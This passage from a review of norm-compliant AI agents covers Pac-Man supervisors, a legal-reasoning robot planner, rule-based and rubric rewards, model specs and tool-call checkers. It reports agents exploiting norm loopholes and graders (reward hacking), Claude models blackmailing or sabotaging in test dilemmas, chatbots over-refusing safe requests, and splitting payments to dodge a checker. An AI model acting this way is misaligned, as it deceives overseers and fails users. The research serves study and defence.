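Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car whose route includes a private road it may not enter. The supervisor stops the car at the entrance, so it has to turn round and find another way, although it could have taken a lawful route from the start. If the street leading there is one-way, the car must either enter the private road or reverse illegally. The supervisor had no reason to intervene earlier, because every turn up to that point was lawful. With norm-guided training, the penalty for entering the private road also lowers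 the values of the turns that lead to it, so the car learns to take another route.

In the large maze, the lack of foresight did much less damage:

| | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 90.8% | 1,546 | 1.669 |
| Norm-guided training | 91.9% | 1,228 | 0.034 |
| Run-time checking alone | 91.1% | 1,216 | 0.043 |
| Both | 90.4% | 1,204 | 0.021 |

These agents trained for 300 games instead of 250, so the figures differ slightly from the earlier ones for the same maze. Pac-Man has more room in this maze, and losing a move rarely makes him lose the game. The differences in win rate are small enough to be due to chance.

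Neufeld concludes from the second and third rows that training works better than checking, presumably because a trained Pac-Man avoids some of the corridors where two scared ghosts can trap him. A difference of nine ghosts in 1,000 games is weak evidence for this. The last row is better evidence, because the supervisor removes avoidable violations in both of the last two rows. The remaining violations should almost all come from traps, and training cut them from 43 to 21.

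An agent with foresight can also break a norm now to avoid breaking it more often later. Neufeld trained the merchant on a map with four dangerous areas, where it could either enter the second area or go around it and then have to cross two more. The trained merchant entered the second area. A supervisor would have removed that move because a lawful one was available, and the merchant would then have committed two further violations instead of one. Adding run-time checks to a well-trained policy can therefore reduce compliance.

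### Training with forbidden moves removed

Neufeld also tried a simpler way to give the agent foresight, which was to run the supervisor during training so that the agent learned its Q-values with the forbidden moves already gone. The results in the small maze were as follows:

| Norms | Checking during test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not eat ghosts | No | 54.8% | 223 | 0.478 |
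| Do not eat ghosts | Yes | 80.5% | 417 | 0.138 |
| Do not eat ghosts or enter the power pellet's cell | No | 58.3% | 226 | 0.302 |
| Do not eat ghosts or enter the power pellet's cell | Yes | 81.2% | 401 | 0 |

Without checks in the test games, Pac-Man ate many ghosts because he had learned nothing about the forbidden moves, whose Q-values were still at the initial 0. If the lawful moves in some state have Q-values of −12 and −30, a forbidden move at 0 has the highest value, so Pac-Man takes it.

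With the checks on, Pac-Man ate 138 ghosts in 1,000 games. He should have eaten none, since this maze has only one ghost and the supervisor alone had kept the count at zero. Every case came from the quirk described earlier, in which a ghost becomes scared just as Pac-Man runs into it in the power pellet's cell and the supervisor records no violation.

Neufeld and colleagues first noticed the quirk through a single unreported blue ghost. It seemed to be a rare accident because it did not recur with a better-trained agent, but that agent had learned to play without the supervisor and could earn its 200 points by eating scared ghosts in the ordinary way. When the supervisor blocked this during training, an agent could earn those points only through the quirk.

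How often one agent uses a gap in the norms therefore does not reliably predict how often another will. The norm-guided agent with run-time checks used the quirk only once in 1,000 games, and it is not clear why, since its training did not penalise the move either. A designer who finds such a gap should assume that some later agent will learn to use it, and should close it even if it has caused only one violation so far.

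Forbidding the pellet's cell closed this gap, and Pac-Man still won 81.2% of his games under run-time checks. A similar norm had reduced the win rate in the large maze to 13.9%, but that policy was trained without it. The comparison is rough because the mazes differ, but it suggests that an agent can cope with a forbidden cell if it is trained with the restriction.

In the large maze, removing forbidden moves only during training barely reduced the number of ghosts Pac-Man ate. Without checks in the test games, he ate 1.53 per game, nearly as many as with no norms. Neufeld attributes this to traps, where no lawful move was left and the supervisor had to let Pac-Man eat a ghost. He received 200 points each time, so he kept learning that ghosts are worth eating.

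### Exceptions that an agent triggers on purpose

An agent can also exploit an exception that the designer deliberately wrote, like the taxi that waited until evening so that it was allowed to speed. Alcaraz proposes tracking who caused the exception. An agent is responsible for an exception if it chose an action that made the exception more likely when another available action would not have. The agent learns a separate value for acts that are allowed only because it caused the exception, and gives this value less priority than actual violations but more than its reward.

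Alcaraz tested the idea on six small decision problems. In one, a tram may exceed the speed limit only if it is late, so it waits at a stop to pick up more passengers and then speeds. An agent that only maximised its reward behaved as intended in one problem, the basic version of the method did so in four, and a version that also looked for a fully compliant route to the goal did so in five. The last version behaved as intended in all six because it also excused an agent that triggered the exception while pursuing another legitimate goal, such as sharing energy with its neighbours.

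Each problem has at most a handful of states, and the last two versions need someone to label the agent's goals. The method also depends on the program detecting that an exception applies. It would not have detected Pac-Man's trick with the power pellet, because no exception was involved and the move broke no written norm.

### A permission the agent could not learn

The large maze also showed that a trained agent can fail to make use of a change in the norms. In Neufeld's test with a permission to eat only the blue ghost, the norm-guided agent ignored the permission until its features told the two ghosts apart. Run-time checking did not have this problem:

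| | Features | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten (permitted) | Orange ghosts eaten (forbidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-guided training | Ghosts nearby | 91.7% | 1,226 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Run-time checking alone | Ghosts nearby | 89.1% | 1,351 | 0.831 | 0 |
| Norm-guided training | One for each ghost | 94.4% | 1,424 | 0.813 | 0.020 |

Under run-time checking, the permission took effect at once, even with the old features, because the supervisor identified each ghost from its own facts and the policy already favored eating both. The norm-guided agent needed new features and new training, but then it won more games and scored higher than the agent with checks alone. It still ate 20 orange ghosts in 1,000 games, whereas the supervisor allowed none.

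Anyone who changes the norms for a trained agent has to check whether its features can express the distinctions the new norms make. Neufeld describes this as manual work that may be impossible in complex environments. Neural networks should help because they learn their own features, but they still can't learn a distinction that is missing from their input.

### What the layer explains and what it does not

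The table applies Neufeld's three audit questions to four designs, and adds two more questions that matter to whoever maintains the agent.

| | Hand-written rewards | Norm-guided training | Run-time checking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the action comply? | Clear only if the rewards cover every exception | The prover can answer afterwards | The prover answers before the move | As for run-time checking |
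| Under which norms? | No record | Those used in training, if someone kept them | Those in force at that step | As for run-time checking |
| By what reasoning? | No record | The prover can derive it again | The prover derives it before the move | As for run-time checking |
| Why did the policy choose it? | It had the highest total | It had the highest combined total or rank | It had the highest total among the moves left | It had the highest combined total or rank among the moves left |
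| What has to change with the norms? | The rewards and the policy | The written norms and the policy | The written norms | The written norms at once, the policy later |

In the last three designs, the normative layer decides whether an action is a violation and can justify its verdict, but it can't explain why the policy chose that action. Suppose a norm-guided delivery robot crosses on red, and an engineer submits the state and the action to the prover. If the prover finds no violation, Neufeld concludes that the norms, or their translation into rules, are too permissive, and the engineer has to correct them and retrain the robot. If the prover finds a violation, the layer has classified the action correctly, but Neufeld says that the engineer still doesn't know why the robot crossed.

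An engineer can partly diagnose a violation because a norm-guided agent keeps a separate Q-value for the norms. If that value is close to 0 for crossing, the robot did not predict a violation, probably because it met the situation too rarely in training or could not distinguish it from a lawful one. If the value is strongly negative, the robot predicted the violation but the time saved outweighed it, which suggests that the weight on the norms is too low. This helps the engineer find the cause, but it does not explain the violation in terms of norms.

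Neufeld suggests that when norms change, the supervisor can enforce the new ones while the agent retrains. The agent will obey them from its next move, but until it has retrained it will plan badly, like the car at the private road.

Using both methods means running the prover throughout training and again at every step of operation. For agents that store how many norms each action broke during training, Neufeld proposes reducing this computation by calling the supervisor only when that number is above zero. But the number is also zero for any action the agent never tried in that state, so this shortcut would skip the supervisor in some of the cases where the policy most needs checking.

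### Legal reasoning inside a planner

An agent that plans while it operates can look ahead without training on the norms. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, built the same kind of logic into the motion planner of a simulated robot arm. The arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells to the cell diagonally or directly opposite. The central cell starts closed. A yellow sign means the arm must first take the cube to a yellow cell, as if showing a pass at a checkpoint. The sign then turns green, and the cube may enter the central cell. If the cube has already crossed the central cell, the sign turns red instead and the arm must stop.

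The planner considers sequences of up to three pushes. For each push, a learned world model predicts the result, and a second program reads the cube's position from the prediction. The logic program uses such readings as facts to derive what is forbidden. The planner discards any push that would put the cube in a forbidden place, executes the first push of the best remaining plan, and then plans again.

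Waldner and colleagues compared this arm with one that ignored the law and one that penalised violations by the equivalent of half a cell's width of progress towards the goal. Each arm had 400 attempts. The last two columns are based only on the rule that closes the central cell, interpreted in two ways.

| | Reached the goal | Whole cube stayed out of the central cell | Centre of the cube stayed out |
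|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the law | 99.8% | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Treats violations as a cost | 95.8% | 44.8% | 55.7% |
| Discards illegal pushes | 66.2% | 65.5% | 94.8% |

The arm that weighed a penalty for violations against its reward still committed them in more than half of its attempts, much as Pac-Man keeps eating ghosts when the penalty is below 200. The third arm complied far more often but reached its goal in only two-thirds of its attempts. Much of this shortfall comes from the rules of the test, since an arm that breaks the law gets a red sign and has to stop.

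Under all the rules together, the third arm complied in 64.7% of its attempts. Mistakes about the cube's position caused most of the violations. When Waldner and colleagues gave the same planner the true positions, it complied in 93%. The predictions were off by 3.1 centimetres on average, but by at least 19 centimetres, more than a whole cell, in the worst 1% of pushes. Planning with a 4-centimetre margin around the cube raised compliance to 88.7%, and the arm also reached its goal more often.

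Wrong positions also created duties that did not apply. One norm requires the arm to move the cube out of the central cell if it entered illegally. The program derived this duty 129 times for the third arm, and in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the central cell. A count of violations would not include these mistakes, although they made the arm do unnecessary work. Waldner and colleagues found them because the system logs every verdict with the rule and facts behind it, so they could compare those facts with the true positions.

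The rule doesn't specify whether "in the cell" applies to the whole cube or only to its centre. The two right-hand columns show that this choice changes the third arm's compliance by 29 percentage points. Counting only the moments when the cube is at rest, instead of its whole path, raises the figure to 97.8%. The logic program provides no way to choose between these readings. Waldner and colleagues recommend that each rule be accompanied by its drafters' intended interpretation, so that others can check the engineer's choice.

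The planner could also adapt to a new norm during an attempt. At the third step of each attempt, Waldner and colleagues added a duty to return the cube to its starting cell and withdrew any permission to be in the centre. The cube was in the central cell at that point in 152 of the 400 attempts, and in 114 of those the arm had moved it to a lawful cell by the next step. The arm brought the cube back to the start in 329 of the 400 attempts. A trained policy would have needed retraining to plan for the new duty.

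This design addresses the private-road problem only as far as the planner looks ahead, which here is three pushes. It is also slow because the planner took 12.5 seconds for each push, long enough for a delivery robot at walking pace to travel about 17 metres. The logic took only 16.6 milliseconds per verdict.

The dialogue agent in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) checks each plan before its first step. It learns norms from what people tell it, such as "do not share my medical records" followed later by "you may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking". The person's permission is a precondition of every plan, so the agent carries out a plan only if it can prove that the person would allow it. A later permission makes an exception to an earlier, broader ban, and a later ban cancels any earlier permission it covers. If nobody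 has said anything, the agent follows a default chosen by the designer, either to forbid, which suits medical records, or to permit. Olson and colleagues prove that these rules never make the same act both permissible and impermissible.

In this system, norms can only stop a plan. If the person says "you must share my health conditions with my children", the agent treats this as permission and shares them only when doing so serves another goal. The supervisor in Pac-Man and the robot arm's planner can also require an action.

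### How far the results extend

The sizes of these effects differ between settings. Run-time checking alone cut the win rate by 22 percentage points in the small maze but had no visible effect in the large one, even though the game was the same and the norms were almost the same. The reasons for the pattern apply more generally. Any policy that learned without the norms can run into dead ends when a supervisor enforces them, and any policy that learned from a limited number of trials can make mistakes in situations it rarely met.

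Some of the methods do not work beyond small games in their present form. Strict ranking left Pac-Man motionless in the large maze, and Neufeld sees no obvious way to use violation counting there because it also relies on strict ranking. Neufeld also expects the computation needed to run a theorem prover at every step to limit the practical use of both training and checking. The later work on restraining bolts, which trains neural networks under norms, avoids that computation but has difficulties with conflicting norms.

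Alcaraz lists similar gaps for a supervisor based on arguments. It has been tried only with Q-learning on small grids, and nobody knows whether an agent with a neural network would learn well from it. The supervisor has no formal guarantees, and it needs facts such as "a parking space is near", which are hard to extract from a continuous stream of sensor data. Researchers also tend to build a new environment for each paper, which makes their results hard to compare. Alcaraz calls for shared test environments with data from which agents can learn the norms.

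The robot arm is closer to a real machine because it has to work out the facts from camera images. But it is still a simulation with one object, a cube whose rotation the experimenters locked, and the sign changed colour according to the cube's true position instead of the arm's estimate. Even under these simplified conditions, errors about the cube's position account for about four-fifths of the attempts in which the law-abiding arm broke the law. Pac-Man is always given the ghosts' positions, so the scores from the two mazes contain no errors of this kind.

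## Written norms and rewards for language-model agents

Many current agents are built on language models, programs trained to predict text. They answer questions and act by calling other programs, for example to send an email or make a payment. Designers can give them norms in ordinary English. In training, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the model's reply. Someone still has to decide which replies to punish and how heavily. A theorem prover can't process a reply written in English, so a second language model, called the grader, usually checks it against the written rules.

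### Rule-based rewards

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe an early version of this method from OpenAI in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. Their chatbot had to refuse requests such as those for advice on committing a crime, but answer harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Developers usually trained chatbots on human rankings of replies, but annotators given vague instructions fall back on their own assumptions. In one experiment, some annotators preferred replies about self-harm that gave an American hotline number, which would not have helped users outside the US.

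Mu and colleagues instead split the policy into propositions, true-or-false statements about a reply such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". The grader estimates the probability that each is true. Written rules then sort replies into classes. If the chatbot should refuse a request, for example, the ideal reply refuses without judging the user, and a reply with forbidden content belongs to the worst class.

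The total reward is

R = H + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

H is a helpfulness score from a model trained on human preferences that ignore safety. Each φ is the grader's probability for one proposition or class, and each w is a weight. To find the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four replies of known quality for each of about 6,700 prompts. They then adjusted the weights so that, as far as possible, each better reply outscored each worse one by at least 1 point. If H is 2 for a guide to burglary and 0.5 for a polite refusal, the rules must favour the refusal by 2.5 points. The weight for the public civility game came from a similar comparison, but with a proof that covered every policy rather than a fit to a set of examples.

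Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal reply down to −1 for forbidden content, and then multiplied them all by ten. The results are for a medium-sized chatbot:

| Weights | Replies without forbidden content | Safe requests not refused | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Set by hand | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Set by hand, times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

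(Mu and colleagues appear to have swapped the headings of the first two columns in their appendix. The order here fits their discussion of the results.)

The hand-set weights were probably too small to affect style. An ideal refusal scored 1 and an acceptable but clumsy one ⅓, so the clumsy refusal got the higher total score whenever its H score was more than 0.67 higher. Multiplying the weights by ten raised that threshold to 6.7 and improved the style, but the chatbot then refused more safe requests.

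Human evaluators compared three large chatbots without knowing which was which. The one trained with fitted rules avoided forbidden content in 97.3% of cases and refused 3.0% of safe requests. A chatbot trained on human safety rankings avoided forbidden content in every case but refused 15.3% of safe requests. An earlier version of that chatbot had refused every safe request in the test and so achieved a perfect safety score. The rankings used to train it had contained too few examples in which refusing was the wrong answer.

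### How often the grader is wrong

On 518 replies that the researchers labelled by hand, the largest grader judged 93.6% of propositions correctly on average. The next three sizes scored 74.8%, 68.1% and 43.8%, so the smallest did worse than chance. For requests the chatbot should refuse, the reward uses about 15 propositions, so at that accuracy even the largest grader gets about one wrong per reply.

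Chatbots trained with smaller graders were about as safe as those trained with larger ones but refused more safe requests. Wrong labels had a similar effect on the car in an earlier example, which stopped making lawful turns when the penalties for false alarms became too large.

Graders can also rate the same replies differently. Mu and colleagues had three automated tools check answers to 790 unsafe prompts from real users. The tools rated 95% to 96% of answers acceptable for the chatbot trained with rule-based rewards, and 69%, 74% and 86% for the chatbot trained only to be helpful. The close agreement on the first chatbot is some evidence that it had not merely learned to score well with its own grader. But the 17-point spread for the second means that its measured violation rate depends heavily on the tool used.

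### Rubrics and the price of a violation

More recent work often uses a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for a particular request. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats training on questions with one checkable answer as the special case of a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how rubrics extend reinforcement learning to open-ended questions, whose answers vary too much to compare with a reference answer.

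A rubric can allow points for other qualities to offset the penalty for breaking the law, even if nobody intended this. Suppose a letting agency trains an assistant to write advertisements in a country where landlords may not turn away families. The rubric awards 0.2 each for a friendly tone, a length under 80 words and an invitation to book a viewing, and it deducts 0.5 for breaking the law. A landlord asks for an advertisement that says "no children".

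| Reply | Style | Law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the advertisement as requested | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Declines in one sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Writes it without the unlawful line | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The unlawful advertisement scores 0.1 points higher than declining. An assistant that discovers the third reply will learn to write lawful advertisements instead. But if the landlord wants a notice whose only purpose is to keep families away, no lawful version exists, and the assistant learns to write the unlawful one.

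To prevent this, the penalty must exceed 0.6, or 0.75 if the grader misses one violation in five. Adding a fourth style criterion worth 0.2 raises these thresholds to 0.8 and 1, even though the entry for the law stays the same.

Rewarding compliance instead of punishing violations makes no difference. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) calculates the reward by dividing the total weight of the satisfied criteria by the total weight of all criteria. If "obeys the law" is a criterion worth 0.5, the unlawful advertisement still scores higher, at 0.6/1.1, or 0.55, than declining, at 0.5/1.1, or 0.45.

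The agency could choose a very large weight, but that can interfere with training. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses a weighted sum of several safety scores to train models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When one weight was four times as large as the others, training became noticeably unstable and the final results were worse. The agency could also rank the law first, so that an unlawful reply gets no reward for style. The reward then depends on a single judgement of whether the reply is lawful, and a lawful reply wrongly judged unlawful loses its whole reward.

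### Models that exploit the grader

A model can raise its score without doing what the score is meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found two ways this happens with rubrics. Either the grader gives credit for criteria that stronger graders mark as unmet, or it applies the rubric correctly but the rubric leaves something out.

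Using some of the strongest available models as graders reduced the second problem but did not remove it. Graders given the rubric preferred the trained model's replies to those of the same model before training, but similar graders without a rubric preferred the earlier ones. A model can gain points by meeting every listed criterion while its replies become less accurate, less relevant or too long. The rubric left out these faults, just as the red-light rules left out U-turns.

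To detect grader errors during training, *Rubric Dropout* tests the model on unfamiliar prompts every 20 steps. The training grader and a stronger grader from a different model family both mark the replies. If the training grader credits more and more criteria that the stronger one rejects, the model is probably learning to score well with the training grader without meeting the criteria. The stronger grader also makes mistakes, so a disagreement does not prove that the training grader is wrong. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by planting known biases in the grader. They can then see when a model starts to exploit a bias, and study which biases are easy to discover and which are easy to exploit.

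Designers can also make the rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each step, so that the model never trains on exactly the same rubric twice. A legal criterion should probably be exempt, because in any step without it the unlawful advertisement earns its full 0.6. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training. Clearer instructions for the grader help too. In *SAVeR²*, explicit guidelines for scoring both the reasoning and the answer brought the grader's scores much closer to those of human annotators.

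### OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution

Rubrics apply to particular requests, but developers also publish general statements of how their models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version of the company's Model Spec on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists the five values around which it is organised: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls the first the foundation. It means working out what people intend and value, not just following their literal words.

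The Model Spec ranks instructions mainly by who gives them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version of October 2025, has five levels of authority:

- Root rules come only from the Model Spec and its detailed policies, and nobody can override them in a conversation.
- System rules come from OpenAI, which can vary them between products.
- Developer instructions come from companies that build applications on the model.
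- User instructions come from the person using the application.
- Guidelines are defaults that give way even to an implied wish.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new version with the previous one and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. One exception is the principle on controlling side effects, which moved from the root level to the user level, so users can now explicitly override it.

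The lower levels work much like defeasible rules. Under one guideline, the model should not swear, but a user can implicitly override this by asking it to talk like a realistic pirate. Only an explicit instruction overrides a user-level default. Within a level, later instructions replace earlier ones, although the model may have to check what the user wants. Mowshowitz discusses a user who asks the model not to let them order sweets on impulse. If the user later orders a lava cake, the model should check before placing the order, unless the user adds "even though I told you not to".

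The 2025 version made inaction the default when two root-level principles conflict. That works for most root-level rules because they are prohibitions, and a model can't break a prohibition by doing nothing. It would not have helped the merchant who had to cross a dangerous area to reach the market, because staying at home also broke a norm.

Much still depends on the model's judgement. A lower instruction no longer applies if it conflicts with the "implied intent" of a higher one, and no list can settle every case in advance. The five values also conflict with each other. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach anyone what to do in hard cases.

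OpenAI wants its models to follow the chain of command rather than maximise good outcomes. According to its *Our approach to the Model Spec*, benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and the company does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. An agent with an ethical utility function would instead weigh the benefits itself.

Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its model Claude should behave, relies more on judgement than the Model Spec does. Mu and colleagues objected that the company's original constitutional method used general principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful", which left the model to decide what counted as harm. Mowshowitz says the current constitution emphasises character and virtue, whereas the Model Spec sets out principles and rules of action. An auditor can check a single reply against a rule about who may override whom, but needs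 many replies to find out whether a model has a trait such as honesty.

### Training on reasons

A published norm changes a model's behaviour only if the model is trained to follow it. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec. Anthropic has compared ways of training its models to follow its own constitution more closely. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues measured how often Claude models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, where a model could further its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

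Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests and in which the AI always declined to misbehave. This cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then produced new examples by giving the model extra instructions, such as to think carefully and respect established rules, and removed those instructions before training. The AI also declined in these examples, but it more often explained its ethical reasons. Training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3%, and a set nearly three times as large reduced it to about 1%.

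In another set of training examples, which did not resemble the tests, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice in line with the constitution. Training on this set matched the best result with 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 85 million. The model also did better on a broader automated audit than models trained on the test-like examples. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the last step, in which Claude revised each answer against the relevant part of the constitution, the rate was 19%.

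They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, few of which resembled the tests. With a large collection of both, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the benefits of this training persisted through later reinforcement learning.

The reasons here are part of the training data, unlike notes beside the numbers in a reward table, and they seem to affect how the model acts in situations that nobody listed. Training directly on the test cases can also improve the test score without improving behaviour elsewhere, in which case the test no longer reveals the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

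These results come from one company's models and a few kinds of scenario, and Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why the methods work. They say the methods can't replace good rewards and may become less effective as models grow more capable, although they have seen no sign of a decline yet.

A model that can state its reasons isn't necessarily acting on them. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on documents answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently. An auditor who asks a model about its norms may therefore learn more about what it has read about Claude than about what it will do.

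### Checking tool calls before they run

A separate program can also check a language-model agent's actions as it runs. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduces a small language for writing the rules this program enforces. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition and an enforcement step. For example, if the agent tries to make a payment (the trigger) of more than €1,000 (the condition), the program could require the user's confirmation (the enforcement step). The program can also make the agent re-examine its plan. *AgentSpec* has versions for agents that run code, for robots and for self-driving cars.

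The normative supervisor starts with a list of possible moves and removes the forbidden ones. A language-model agent has no such list, since it can write an email in countless ways, so the checker can only accept each action the agent proposes, stop it or refer it to someone. When every option breaks a norm, the checker therefore can't score them all to find the least bad one.

Rules of this kind are easy to read and quick to change, and the amount of a payment is already a number in the tool call, but they share the weaknesses of other written definitions. An agent that needs to pay €1,800 can make two payments of €900 without triggering the rule. The designer could limit the daily total, but the program would have to keep a record of earlier payments. A rule against sending medical information to outsiders is harder to apply, because another model usually has to identify medical information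 in ordinary text first.

When violations are rare, even a fairly accurate checker stops more lawful actions than violations. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls a day and 10 of them break a rule. A checker that catches 90% of violations and wrongly stops 2% of lawful calls will stop 9 violations and about 20 lawful calls. If a person has to confirm each stopped call, more than two-thirds of the requests will be false alarms, and the person may start approving them without reading them. If the checker is a language model that takes a second per call, it also adds almost 17 minutes of waiting per day.

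### Comparing a grader with a theorem prover

Norms are much easier to write for a grader than in formal logic. "Refusals should not be judgmental" is a usable rule as it stands, and Mu and colleagues improved their instructions by rewording them after looking at the grader's mistakes. The red-light rule needed six lines of logic, two of them only to make the derivation work. People without training in logic, including the lawyers and officials who know the norms best, can read, criticise and rewrite a rubric.

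The grader's verdict is harder to check than a theorem prover's. When asked whether a refusal is judgmental, the grader returns a probability, such as 0.8, with no derivation. It can write an explanation, but the explanation may not describe how it reached the number. With a theorem prover, an engineer can follow each step from the facts to the prohibition and will get the same result next year. A company that replaces its grader with a newer model may get different verdicts from the same rules.

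It also becomes harder to see how vague terms are interpreted. A grader separates judgmental language from acceptable language, but its threshold, unlike the one-metre limit in the red-light rules, is not written down, and people can find it only by testing many examples.

The two methods can be combined. Mu and colleagues used the grader to answer narrow questions, such as whether a reply contains an apology, and used written rules to decide which combinations of answers were ideal or unacceptable. A designer could pass the grader's answers as facts to a theorem prover, which would handle exceptions and priorities. An auditor could then check the reasoning line by line and test the grader separately on each question. The proof would still be only as reliable as the grader's answers, as with the robot arm that misjudged where the cube was.
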